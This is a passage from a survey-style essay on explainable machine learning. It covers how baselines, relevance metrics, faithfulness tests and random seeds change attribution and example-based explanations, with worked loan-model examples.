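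Higgs and colleagues also sorted seven methods into three families: plain gradients, gradients weighted by the input, and methods with an explicit baseline, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. They then used the known Lorenz equations to calculate a reference explanation for each family, putting the equations' gradients into the family's formula in place of the network's. With one unusual method left out, the sizes of each method's scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for its own family, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with the references for the other families. The formulas disagree even when they use gradients from the true equations, so the network cannot be the cause.

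This is good evidence that the families measure different things, but no evidence that each is worth measuring, because each reference explanation uses the formula of the methods it tests. The view also predicts that two methods will agree when they address the same question, and this largely held. Integrated gradients and SHAP gave similar results when both used the average state as the baseline.

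### Five choices and a checklist

Sarpong and Commey extend the argument to all five choices in their taxonomy: the value function, the baseline, the path, the perturbation distribution (which altered inputs count as nearby) and the conservation rule (what the method passes back through the network). They argue that each choice settles part of the question, so a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. They consider baseline dependence a failure if the researcher does not state the baseline, or presents the result as canonical when another baseline would change it. Otherwise, they write, baseline dependence is "the correct behaviour".

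Many analysts would fail this test without knowing it, because some methods have a hidden baseline. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each feature by its gradient, has no baseline setting, but Higgs and colleagues explain that it implicitly compares the input with zero. As with Captum's default baseline, the meaning of that zero depends on how the analyst scaled the data.

The ten-item checklist in the survey is meant to bring such assumptions into the open. Sarpong and Commey illustrate it with a credit-risk model:

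| What to report | Entry for the credit-risk model |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Boosted decision trees; probability of default for one applicant |
| 2. Features, and any processing of the scores for display | The 14 columns of the data set |
| 3. Baseline | 1,000 records from the training data |
| 4. Value function or perturbation distribution | Interventional |
| 5. Path or sampling method | Exact calculation for trees |
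| 6. Mathematical properties | Completeness, symmetry and several others |
| 7. Approximation error and randomness | No sampling error |
| 8. Sanity checks | Very different scores from a randomised model (cosine similarity below 0.1) |
| 9. Faithfulness or stability | Infidelity (error in predicting the effect of altered inputs) of 0.012 |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

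A specialist could work out from items 1, 3 and 4 that the scores explain why this applicant's estimated risk differs from the average for 1,000 earlier records, but no item requires the researcher to state this or say who wanted to know. The checklist also covers only part of a chain. Item 2 includes thresholds applied to the scores, but the survey leaves out example-based explanations, so no item covers the relevance metric or the layer used in retrieval.

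### The disagreement problem

The view also offers a new reading of a finding in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees counted explanations as disagreeing if the top features, their order or their signs differed. Twenty-four thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, so they already accepted part of the view.

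Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four data sets. One was COMPAS, which describes criminal defendants by seven features, such as age and number of prior crimes. For a neural network trained on this data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants. Agreement was worse for a model that sorted news sentences by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations.

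Some of this disagreement seems to arise because the methods address different questions. On COMPAS, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Input×Gradient agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs did not agree well. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how the output responds to small changes around the input, while the other two measure contributions relative to a baseline.

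In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the gradient and integrated gradients give very different but correct figures for the same input. The function f = 1 − e^(−5x) rises steeply and then flattens out. At x = 1 its gradient is only about 0.034, so a further small increase in x would have little effect. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 gives x a score of about 0.993, because x accounts for the whole rise from zero.

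Some disagreements can still be a problem under this reading. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking first that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their value functions and baselines, and then measuring the approximation error in each. A researcher should report a real disagreement only if all of these match. If the same method with the same settings ranks the features differently on different runs, the method is unstable, and different questions cannot explain the result. Krishna and colleagues had dealt with approximation error by increasing the number of samples until the scores settled, so different questions probably explain much of the disagreement they found. But they did not set out to vary one choice at a time, so their results cannot show how much.

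Practitioners did not seem to resolve disagreements by thinking about the question. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The main reasons for preferring one were the method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb to settle the matter, five had no clear way to do so, and two used a measure such as fidelity. (The paper's headline figure of 86% for people who were unsure or used ad hoc rules refers to 12 of these 14.)

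### Mixed questions in a multiverse

Statisticians have made a similar argument about multiverse analysis, which runs every defensible specification and reports the spread of results. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn that this spread is hard to interpret unless all the analyses estimate exactly the same quantity, called the estimand. Different research questions can have different answers, so if a multiverse mixes them, the spread reflects uncertainty about which question to ask as well as uncertainty about the answer.

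Auspurg (2025) reanalysed a large multiverse in political science and found that many of the models were no longer justified once the estimand was clearly fixed. Those models had produced much of the variation. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) examined a project where many teams had analysed the same data, and found that the teams differed much less when the comparison included only analyses that plausibly shared an estimand.

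The loan example shows the same thing on a small scale. Its eight specifications split evenly between cases A and B, but three of the four with the zero baseline retrieve A, and three of the four with the average applicant as the baseline retrieve B. Reporting an even split would make the explanation look random, but someone who had settled on either baseline would see a clear majority for one case.

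Rohrer and colleagues also give the main reason for caution about this argument, which is that researchers often state their questions loosely, leaving themselves free to choose the estimand as well as the method. A bank could calculate the reasons for a refusal with both of the comparison groups that the CFPB accepts, and send whichever set was less likely to bring a complaint. The letter would contain a correct answer to a legitimate question, but the bank would still have steered the applicant. Rohrer and colleagues therefore think it can be sensible to mix estimands when criticising a study, as long as its researchers might plausibly have tried them. A multiverse with both baselines overstates the uncertainty about either question, but it accurately shows how much an analyst can change the reason given by leaving the question open.

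### Lost questions and unasked ones

Even a carefully chosen question is easily lost in a chain. The attribution stage might correctly show that this applicant differs from the average applicant just above the passing mark mainly in time in the job. Later stages receive only the feature's name, so the comparison is missing when somebody writes "the loan was approved because of time in the job". Another analyst who started from the zero baseline would write that income was the reason. The two explanations seem to contradict each other, even though the scores behind them are compatible.

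The simple repair for baselines is to carry the comparison through the chain and state it in the final sentence. This works less well for other choices, because the questions they set are hard to put in familiar terms. In layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the prediction backwards through the network, the analyst picks a propagation rule. Higgs and colleagues explain that each rule implies a separate reference for every neuron. There is therefore no single alternative input to name in the final claim.

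Even two methods with the same baseline can disagree for reasons that would mean little to the person receiving the explanation. Take the model f = x₁x₂², again with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives the features ⅓ and ⅔, so x₂ is clearly more important. The single-reference Shapley value gives each of them ½, because neither has any effect without the other. Both sets of scores are complete and both calculations are exact. The scores differ because integrated gradients moves the features together, while the Shapley value switches them on one at a time. An analyst can say that the two methods answer different questions, but someone who asks why the model made its prediction has probably asked neither. Yet with a threshold that keeps only the top feature, the choice of method would change the reason that person receives.

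People who receive explanations usually have one question in mind. A data scientist interviewed by Krishna and colleagues had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against denial in another, and called this "a clear disagreement". Telling this person that both explanations might be correct would not settle which one to use. A refused applicant who wants to know what separated them from successful applicants gets little help from a comparison with somebody who has no income and no job, even if the scores are exact.

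Higgs and colleagues accept this consequence. They recommend that analysts first find out what the user needs to know and then choose a method and baseline to fit, because an explanation can otherwise be "technically correct but practically useless". A farmer deciding when to plant may need an explanation of a single forecast, while a government setting water policy may need to know how the model behaves in general. But once the user's question is fixed, some baselines fit it better than others, and an analyst who uses an ill-fitting one has still made a mistake. Some researchers have gone further and looked for a best baseline.

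## The view that some choices are better and can be tested

An analyst who has settled on a question still has to pick settings, and some may answer the question better than others. On this view, most analyst choices are technical problems that researchers can solve by testing the alternatives and keeping those that do well. An analyst who keeps using a setting that fails these tests is making a mistake, even if the setting is common.

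Example retrieval supports this view best, because researchers can check a retrieved training example in ways they cannot check a map of pixels. They can compare its label with the model's prediction, or retrain the model without it and see what changes.

### Relevance metrics

Many relevance metrics compare a representation of the case, φ, with the same representation of a training example, φ′. The representation can be the raw input, the activations of the last hidden layer (the one just before the output), or the activations of all hidden layers joined into one long list. There are three common ways to compare them:

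- Euclidean distance, ‖φ − φ′‖, where a smaller distance means greater relevance.
- The dot product, ⟨φ, φ′⟩, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.
- The cosine, which divides the dot product by the lengths of φ and φ′, so that only their directions count.

Other metrics compare g and g′, the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's parameters for the case and the training example. The gradient dot product is gᵀg′, and the gradient cosine, which Bacha and George used, again divides by the two lengths. An influence function is

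gᵀH⁻¹g′

where H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the training loss. The result approximates how much the loss on the case would rise if somebody removed the training example and retrained the model. Relative influence is the cosine version of this formula. The Fisher kernel replaces H with a matrix that measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to its parameters.

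### Three tests for retrieved examples

In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) ran three tests on 14 such metrics, using two image, two text and two tabular data sets, with both logistic regression and neural networks.

The model randomization test checks whether a metric depends on the model. The researchers ranked the training examples by relevance using the trained model, and again using a model with random parameters. If the two rankings are similar, the metric mostly reflects the data. In the identical class test, the top-ranked training example must have the class that the model predicted, so an explanation such as "this is a cat because it resembles this dog" fails. For the identical subclass test, the researchers merged the original classes at random into two large ones and trained a model to distinguish them. The top-ranked example then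 had to come from the same original class as the case being explained.

| Relevance metric | Randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance, last layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Distance, all layers | Failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Cosine, raw inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine, last layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
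| Cosine, all layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, raw inputs | Failed | 0.336 | 0.346 |
| Dot product, last layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Dot product, all layers | Failed | 0.630 | 0.488 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel | Passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

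Half of the metrics failed the randomization test: all those computed on raw inputs or on all layers, and the dot product on the last layer. Among those that passed, the success rate on the identical class test ranged from 0.226 to 0.996. Hanawa and colleagues recommended the gradient cosine.

They also found that the dot products did badly because examples with large numbers can score highly even when they match poorly. Suppose the case has the representation (1, 0), a good match has (1, 0) and a poor match has (2, 10). The dot products are 1 and 2, so the poor match wins. The cosines are 1 and about 0.2, so the good match wins. Influence functions, the Fisher kernel and the gradient dot product kept selecting the same few training examples with very large gradients, whatever the case was. Switching to the cosine often fixed this. For a small image network on CIFAR10, a set of everyday photographs,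 it raised the success rate on the identical class test from 0.20 to 0.93 for the Fisher kernel, but only from 0.10 to 0.12 for influence functions.

These results rule out some metrics convincingly, but the case for the winner is weaker than 0.996 suggests. The gradient of the loss depends on the training example's label, while distances between embeddings don't use labels. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that

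gradient cosine = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

where x is the input and r is the residual, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. With two classes, a training example of the first class might have the residual (−0.2, 0.2) and one of the second class (0.3, −0.3). The cosine between residuals is therefore 1 for examples of the same class and −1 for examples of different classes. If the inputs are word counts, which are never negative, no example of the wrong class can score above zero. The gradient cosine then passes the identical class test almost by construction. On the subclass test, where the label helps less, its lead over the all-layer cosine was only 0.753 to 0.738.

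The two class tests also measure whether an explanation is plausible to a user, and only the randomization test concerns faithfulness. A training example may have strongly affected a prediction even if its label differs from the predicted one. Influence functions estimate that effect, so their poor score on the class tests doesn't show that they estimate it badly.

Even the randomization test needed a cut-off. The metrics that failed had rank correlations above 0.7 on at least one data set. The last-layer distance and cosine passed with correlations of 0.62 and 0.60 on a data set of image segments, but both would have failed with a cut-off of 0.5.

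### Language models with known sources

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a case where they know which training examples produced the answer. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on invented facts, such as the constant value returned by a made-up function. The model could have learned each fact only from the documents that stated it. The researchers then asked about the fact in a new format and measured recall, the share of the fact's N source documents that a metric ranked in the top N.

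The gradient cosine did poorly here. On the invented functions, TRAK and EK-FAC were the only gradient-based methods that recovered the sources well, and the other gradient-based methods scored below 0.35. On a second task, in which the model learned rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method scored above 0.32. Comparing last-layer representations worked poorly throughout. BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, did well because the invented names were distinctive.

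Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to a setting that few people examine, the loss. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or part of one). They replaced it with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], when computing gradients. The gradients of the two losses point in the same direction but differ in size:

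∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) × ∇(negative log-odds)

When the model has learned a fact so well that it gives the token stating it a probability of 0.99, cross-entropy shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth of the size it would have with log-odds, so the token counts for very little. In one example, changing the loss moved a true source document from 582nd place out of 1,000 to first.

A document's score is also normally an average over all its tokens, most of which are unrelated to the fact. For the gradient dot product in one of the harder versions of the task, recall was 0.01 with the usual settings, 0.35 with the new loss, 0.30 when only the top ten tokens in each document counted, and 1.00 with both changes. On a benchmark that the researchers had not built, the new loss also improved the results of all three methods they tested, by up to 4.9 times.

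This is strong evidence that some settings are better than others. But in the same experiments, the best method depended on how often the test data repeated each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK recovered about 90% of the sources and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK recovered less than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. Yu and colleagues think such differences explain why keyword search beats influence functions in some earlier benchmarks and loses in others. Jiao (2025), in *DATE-LM*, likewise found that no single method was best at all three of selecting training data, filtering toxic text and tracing facts, and that results depended on how each task was set up.

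### Settings inside a retrieval method

After choosing a relevance metric, an analyst still has other settings to choose. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested these settings for influence functions, TRAK and other methods that score training examples. It judged each setting by the linear datamodeling score, which checks predictions about retraining. To compute it, a researcher draws random subsets of the training data, retrains the model on each, and records the output for the case. The researcher then predicts each output by adding up the relevance scores of the examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

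For example, suppose three training examples have relevance scores of 3, 1 and −2. The subset containing the first and second has a total score of 4, the first and third 1, and the second and third −1. If models retrained on these subsets give outputs of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.9, respectively, the ranking by total score is correct for the highest output but reverses the other two, so the rank correlation is 0.5.

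Wang and colleagues computed this score with 50 retrained models in each experiment. They used a small network for handwritten digits, a larger one for photographs and the language model GPT-2. Each time, they tested a grid of values for one or two settings and left the others at their defaults.

One important setting was regularization, a number λ that the method adds to the diagonal of H, or of a matrix that approximates it, so that the matrix has a stable inverse. For one version of influence functions, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the score. The effect of λ also depended on the projection dimension, the number of values to which the method compresses each gradient. Earlier work had found that TRAK, whose default λ is zero, got worse with a larger projection dimension, even though larger projections keep more information. Wang and colleagues found that this happened only because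 λ was too low, and that larger projections gave better scores with a well-chosen λ.

The best number of training epochs (passes through the training data before the analyst saves the model and computes the scores) differed by data set. Five epochs worked best for the digits but poorly for the photographs. More training sometimes lowered the score, and nobody has explained why. So even a thorough test may produce a recommendation that applies to only one model and data set.

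Most analysts can't afford to retrain a model dozens of times to explain one prediction. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a way to choose λ without retraining. With g now the gradient of the model's output for a test case and F the approximation to H, they compute

tₖ = gᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏFg for k = 1, 2 and 3, and then ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃)

where I is the identity matrix. The indicator ξ lies between 0 and 1, and approaches 1 as λ becomes large enough to swamp the differences between directions in F. The analyst averages ξ over some test cases and picks the λ that brings the average closest to 0.5.

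The theory behind this rule is incomplete. It shows that a higher λ improves a measure closely related to the linear datamodeling score as long as ξ is below a second quantity, but calculating that quantity requires retraining. The researchers use 0.5 instead because it worked in all six of their test settings, as did 0.4 and 0.6. The λ chosen this way generally did much better than no regularization and was often close to the best value. The rule covers only λ, so analysts still have to choose the projection dimension and the training epoch.

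These tests also measure retrieval on its own, whereas a chain passes the retrieved examples to another tool, so the best setting for one stage may not be the best for the chain. On the identical class test, last-layer distance scores 0.880 and relative influence 0.779. But when Pezeshkpour and colleagues paired relative influence and Euclidean distance with plain gradients, relative influence exposed the film ratings more often.

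### Proposals for a best baseline

Researchers have also tried to find a correct baseline for attribution. In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue that a baseline should be neutral, meaning that the model is undecided on it. For a two-class model, such an input lies on the decision boundary, where each class has a probability of 0.5. They add that the baseline should resemble real data and be the closest such boundary point to the input, because a path from a distant baseline might cross the boundary several times and mix gradients from different parts of it.

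Their search starts from a data point and moves it towards a randomly chosen example of the opposite class until the prediction reaches 0.5. The steps are larger when the prediction is further from 0.5. On data with two features, the search found the same boundary as an exact method.

"Closest" still needs a definition, and in the loan example the result depends on that definition. The boundary is a score of 8, and the applicant's values are (4, 2, 1). Customer status can only be 0 or 1, so suppose the baseline keeps it at 1.

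| Distance | Closest baseline | Scores for income and years | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw units | (2.92, 0.38, 1) | 2.15 and 4.85 | 31% and 69% |
| Scaled by standard deviation | (1.2, 1.53, 1) | 5.6 and 1.4 | 80% and 20% |

Both baselines score exactly 8 and describe believable applicants. With the 50% threshold, the bank retrieves case B and credits time in the job if it uses the first baseline, but retrieves case A and credits income if it uses the second. The shares also don't reflect the individual applicant. In a linear model, the closest boundary point always lies in the direction set by the weights, so every applicant with a believable baseline of this kind gets the same shares.

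Morasso and colleagues see an advantage in their baseline giving only positive scores in their experiments, because other baselines gave a mix of positive and negative scores that was hard to interpret. But sometimes a feature does count against a prediction, and a user might want to know that. They tested the idea only on synthetic data and only with integrated gradients.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines neutrality by the model's output instead. Its reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability, so the analyst does not have to pick a neutral image. The method follows the Fisher–Rao path from the model's actual prediction to this uniform one. Taking the square root of each probability places every possible prediction on the surface of a sphere, and the Fisher–Rao path is the shortest route across that surface. For a two-class prediction of 90%, the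 halfway point is about 72%, compared with 70% if the probability fell in equal steps.

The method gradually changes the image so that the model's predictions follow this path, and adds up the gradients along the way. Statistical theory singles out the Fisher–Rao geometry, so the route between predictions is not arbitrary. But many images can produce the same prediction, so the method needs further settings to choose among them. These include limits on step size, a damping term and two weights that favour smooth images. Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that some of these settings make the path depend on how the input is represented, which is also the problem with "closest" in the loan example.

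The path may also fail to reach its target, a uniform prediction across all classes. For ResNet-50, an image network with 1,000 classes, the final prediction had an average divergence of 2.4 from uniform, even with one of the step limits switched off. A perfect match would give 0, and complete certainty about one class would give 6.9. The method also took 5 to 22 times as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps.

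It beat ten other methods for five of six networks on one measure of quality when the researchers gradually restored a blurred image. That measure compares the size of the scores with changes in the model's confidence. But the researchers had chosen the method's settings for each network using other quality scores, so its results depend partly on how good those scores are.

### Insertion, deletion and their own baseline

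The main objection to this view is that the tests also contain analyst choices. Insertion and deletion, two of the most common measures of faithfulness for attributions, are a clear example. Deletion removes an input's features one at a time, starting with those the attribution ranks highest, and adds up the model's outputs along the way. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly, so a low total is good. Insertion starts from an empty input and restores the features in the same order, so a high total is good.

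Like the attribution, the test needs a baseline, because the researcher has to replace the missing features with something. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods for ResNet-50, using over 2,000 images. They replaced the pixels with zeros, average values, random noise, shuffled pixels and other substitutes. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the substitute.

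They also showed that this happens in a linear model, so it does not require a complicated network. Without customer status, the loan model is f = 2x₁ + 3x₂. The applicant has an income (x₁) of 4 and 2 years in the job (x₂), and scores 14. Plain gradients return the weights, 2 and 3, and rank years first. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline returns 8 and 6, and ranks income first. The table shows the results of the deletion test for both rankings.

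| Replacement | Outputs if income goes first | Outputs if years goes first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 + 0 = 6 | 8 + 0 = 8 | Income first |
| Value lowered by random noise averaging ½ | 13 + 11.5 = 24.5 | 12.5 + 11.5 = 24 | Years first |

In a linear model, replacing a feature with zero removes its contribution to the output, which is its weight times its value. Subtracting noise that averages ½ lowers the output by half the feature's weight on average, whatever its value. Each change carries over to every later step, so the total output across steps is lowest when the features that cause the largest drops are changed first. Zero-filling favours methods that rank features by weight times value, such as integrated gradients from a zero baseline, Input×Gradient and occlusion (covering one feature at a time). The noise favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank by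 weight alone.

Picard and colleagues prove this for any number of features, but their result for noise has a sign error. They add noise between 0 and 1 to the feature instead of subtracting it. This raises the output of this loan model, so the lowest total comes from removing the feature with the smallest weight first, the opposite of the ranking by plain gradients. Their claim about plain gradients is correct if the noise lowers the feature, as in the table. Their broader conclusion holds whether the noise is added or subtracted, because the best order under noise depends only on the weights, while under zero-filling it also depends on the feature values.

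Insertion looked much better in their experiments, where the ranking of methods for ResNet-50 barely changed across 11 substitutes and 14,000 explanations. But for a linear model, insertion depends on the baseline exactly as deletion does, so the stability had to come from something else. The researchers used the network's internal representations to measure how far each partly restored image was from anything in the training data. About 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike real ones, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images.

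Insertion starts with a blank, noisy or scrambled picture, and methods score best if they make it recognisable in the fewest steps. The score therefore mostly reflects how the network handles strange images, which may have little to do with how it classified the original. Insertion was also slightly unstable with a vision transformer, a different type of image network.

Combining the two tests has not solved the problem. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, but Picard and colleagues found that the ranking under this measure also changed when they tried more substitutes. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that optimises the insertion and deletion curves directly, and it uses the same difference as its final measure. Because the measure is sensitive to such settings, the paper evaluates the method with two kinds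 of substitute and checks how much the choice matters.

A good replacement should remove information without producing a strange image, and Picard and colleagues found that the usual replacements trade one aim against the other. Filling the gap with realistic content from an image generator doesn't help if the model relies on the background. If a network recognises a husky by the snow around it, the generator will replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues propose using an image that produces zero activation in the network's last hidden layer. This reduces the trade-off, but each network needs its own image, and the optimisation may not find the best one.

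A test can also favour a method that resembles it. Martino and Tschiatschek used blurring to remove information in their insertion and deletion tests. BlurIG, which computes its scores along a path of increasingly blurred images, performed best of the ten existing methods on both tests. They suggest that this similarity may explain part of its lead.

### Which test to use

Supporters of this view could reply that researchers should evaluate the tests themselves and keep the good ones, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Sarpong and Commey describe earlier work in which popular measures of faithfulness correlated only weakly with each other, and the method ranked highest on one measure often came last on another. They advise researchers to use several measures and report where the results differ.

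Two measures can disagree even when both work as intended. Suppose a bank's model gives an approval probability of

0.2 + 0.4 × (owns a home or pays property tax) + 0.3 × (steady job)

and an applicant has all three features, for a probability of 0.9. One explanation names home ownership, and the other names the steady job. A sufficiency test keeps only the named feature and checks how much of the prediction survives. Home ownership alone gives 0.6 and the steady job alone gives 0.5, so home ownership is the better explanation. A comprehensiveness test removes the named feature and checks how far the prediction falls. Without home ownership it stays at 0.9, because the property tax still counts, but without the steady job it drops to 0.6. Now the steady job is better.

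Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each reverse the ranking given by either of the others. They argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until a researcher decides which altered inputs to compare, what response from the model would support the explanation, and how to combine the results. More accurate measurement can't settle these decisions, because they determine what the researcher is measuring.

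Much of the argument that each choice sets a different question also applies to the tests. Adding noise checks which feature the model is most sensitive to near the input, while zero-filling checks which feature contributes most in total. Analysts can reject the unsuitable test once they have chosen between those questions, but they can't use the tests to make that choice.

The objection is weaker against tests with a known answer. If a fact was invented for the test, the documents it came from are the right ones to retrieve under any definition of faithfulness that concerns where the model learned its answer. A metric that gives nearly the same ranking for a trained model and a random one explains very little about the trained model. Such tests can rule out bad settings, but several others usually pass, and the results may not hold for ordinary data.

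How an explanation will be used can narrow the remaining choices. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that a US bank proposed for choosing the reasons in a refusal letter. The procedure compares possible letters with the same number of reasons and picks the one whose features have the highest average contribution, measured by Shapley values from a baseline. The letter's legal form and purpose support some parts of this procedure but leave others open, and the method's mathematical properties are not enough to justify those.

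## The view that variation between explanations is measurement error

A setting that does well in tests can still give a different explanation each time an analyst uses it, for instance because the method randomly samples training cases. On this view, such variation is ordinary measurement error. An explanation is an estimate, like an opinion poll, so an analyst should report it with an error bar. In an explanation chain, the analyst should also carry the error through every stage and report how often the same procedure would produce the final claim.

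The loan example shows what such a report would contain. Suppose again that the three baseline values vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that they are normally distributed. With the 50% threshold, income passes only if its score is at least the sum of the other two. The scores average 8, 6 and 1, so income's lead over that sum averages 1, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.87. Income therefore passes in about 70% of runs, and the bank retrieves case A. Years in the job passes in about 5%, which leads to case B. In the remaining quarter, no feature passes and the bank retrieves nothing. Reporting the 70% along with case A tells the applicant how often the analysis gives that result.

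### Error bars for attribution scores

Chiaburu and colleagues treat an explanation as a function of the input, the explanation method's numerical settings and the model's weights. They estimate its variation in two ways. The first-order estimate uses the covariance formula JΣJᵀ. For the Monte Carlo estimate, they add random noise many times, recompute the explanation each time and measure the spread directly. They summarise either result as the mean uncertainty in the explanation:

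MUE = Tr(Σₑ) / (m‖e‖²)

Here Tr(Σₑ) is the sum of the variances of the scores, m is the number of scores, and ‖e‖² is the sum of their squares. In the loan example, the variances sum to 3.5 and the squares to 101, so the MUE is 3.5/303, or about 0.012. This value is small, but income misses the 50% threshold in 30% of runs. The MUE compares the variation with the overall size of the scores and does not account for how close any score is to a cut-off.

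The researchers tested five attribution methods on two small networks, one that classified handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and one that predicted the fuel consumption of cars (Auto MPG). The methods were plain gradients, Input×Gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that passes back only positive signals). The standard deviation of the noise ranged from 0.000001 to 0.5.

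With noise in the weights of the network's last layer, the two estimates agreed for every method. With noise in the input, they agreed for occlusion on both data sets, and for Input×Gradient and integrated gradients on the cars. For plain gradients and guided backpropagation on the cars, both estimates were zero at low noise levels. The network used ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. Such a network is made of linear pieces, so its gradient is constant within each piece.

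The first-order estimate failed for all four gradient-based methods on the digits. As the noise shrank, the estimate fell towards zero, but the measured variation reached a plateau. Chiaburu and colleagues attribute this to the ReLUs, because the plateau disappeared when they removed the ReLUs. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 where its input is zero. If a unit's input is exactly zero, even tiny noise pushes it to one side or the other, so the variance of the slope stays at ¼ as the noise shrinks. This may explain the plateau, but the car network also used ReLUs and showed no plateau, so something else about the digits or their network must have contributed.

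These results average only ten examples from each data set. More importantly for explanation chains, the experiments never vary the analyst's choices, such as occlusion's patch size, its step length and the value it puts in the covered area. Chiaburu and colleagues leave those to future work. An error bar based on these experiments would account for a noisy input or a slightly different model, but not for the different choices another analyst might have made.

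*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calculates error bars for decision trees. A tree sorts cases into groups called leaves and predicts from each leaf's value, which is the share of its training cases that belong to the target class. If 10 of the 30 cases in a leaf defaulted, the leaf's value is 33%. Adding one case with an unknown outcome would make the share 10 or 11 out of 31, so the value could be anywhere from 32% to 35%.

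SHAP scores are weighted sums of the leaf values, so these ranges carry over to the scores. Suppose a tree has two leaves, the applicant falls in the first, and half of the background data falls in each. The score of the only feature is then half the difference between the leaf values. With 30 defaults out of 50 in the first leaf and 10 out of 30 in the second, the score is 0.133. Adding two unknown cases to the first leaf and one to the second gives the score a range of 0.111 to 0.146. The analyst chooses only the total number of unknown cases, and the method can search for the worst way to distribute them. The tree's structure, the background data and the treatment of missing features stay fixed, so this error bar omits the effect of the analyst's choices too.

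Other methods give each score a probability range. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) introduces EAGLE, which reports 90% credible intervals. If two features have wide, overlapping intervals, an analyst cannot tell which matters more. EAGLE gave narrower intervals than two older methods for sample cases from credit and income data.

### Random seeds and unstable rankings

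Many explanation methods use random numbers, which software generates from a starting number called a seed. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, showed that changing only the seed could visibly change an explanation. One method they tested, LIME, hides random segments of an image and records how the prediction changes. For a photograph of a matchstick, LIME produced different maps of the evidence with different seeds.

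Researchers easily overlooked this because they usually reported a method's average accuracy over a whole data set. Suppose the explanations of two images score 0.4 and 0.6 for accuracy with one seed, and 0.6 and 0.4 with another. The average is 0.5 both times, although both explanations have changed. Bansal and colleagues found that the seed barely affected LIME's average score on the insertion test, while changing the number of image segments produced a standard deviation 130 times as large.

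They also found that removing noise can mislead. As they averaged SmoothGrad maps over more noisy copies of an image, the maps for an ordinary ResNet-50 became more like the plain gradient maps of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes to the image. Averaging makes repeated maps agree, but it can hide differences between models that an analyst would want to see.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated noise in the explanation from noise in training. They retrained models with different seeds while keeping the explanation seed fixed, then changed the explanation seed while keeping the trained model fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two data sets with fewer than 1,000 cases each, but the explanation seed caused more on the two with about 45,000 each. The separation is imperfect, because the seed setting in their SHAP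 software doesn't control every random step.

To judge whether a disagreement was large, they compared it with the disagreement between randomly generated explanations. For the sizes of the scores, they divided a fixed total T at random among d features. The expected squared distance between two such explanations is

2T²/(κ + 1) × [1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r)]

where ρ is the average share that goes to the r most important features and κ controls how closely each explanation follows the average. For rankings, they started from a common order and generated random variations on it, with larger departures less likely. They tried several values for ρ, κ and the randomness of the rankings, and used the lowest result as the reference value. They describe these values as yardsticks and not as statistical tests.

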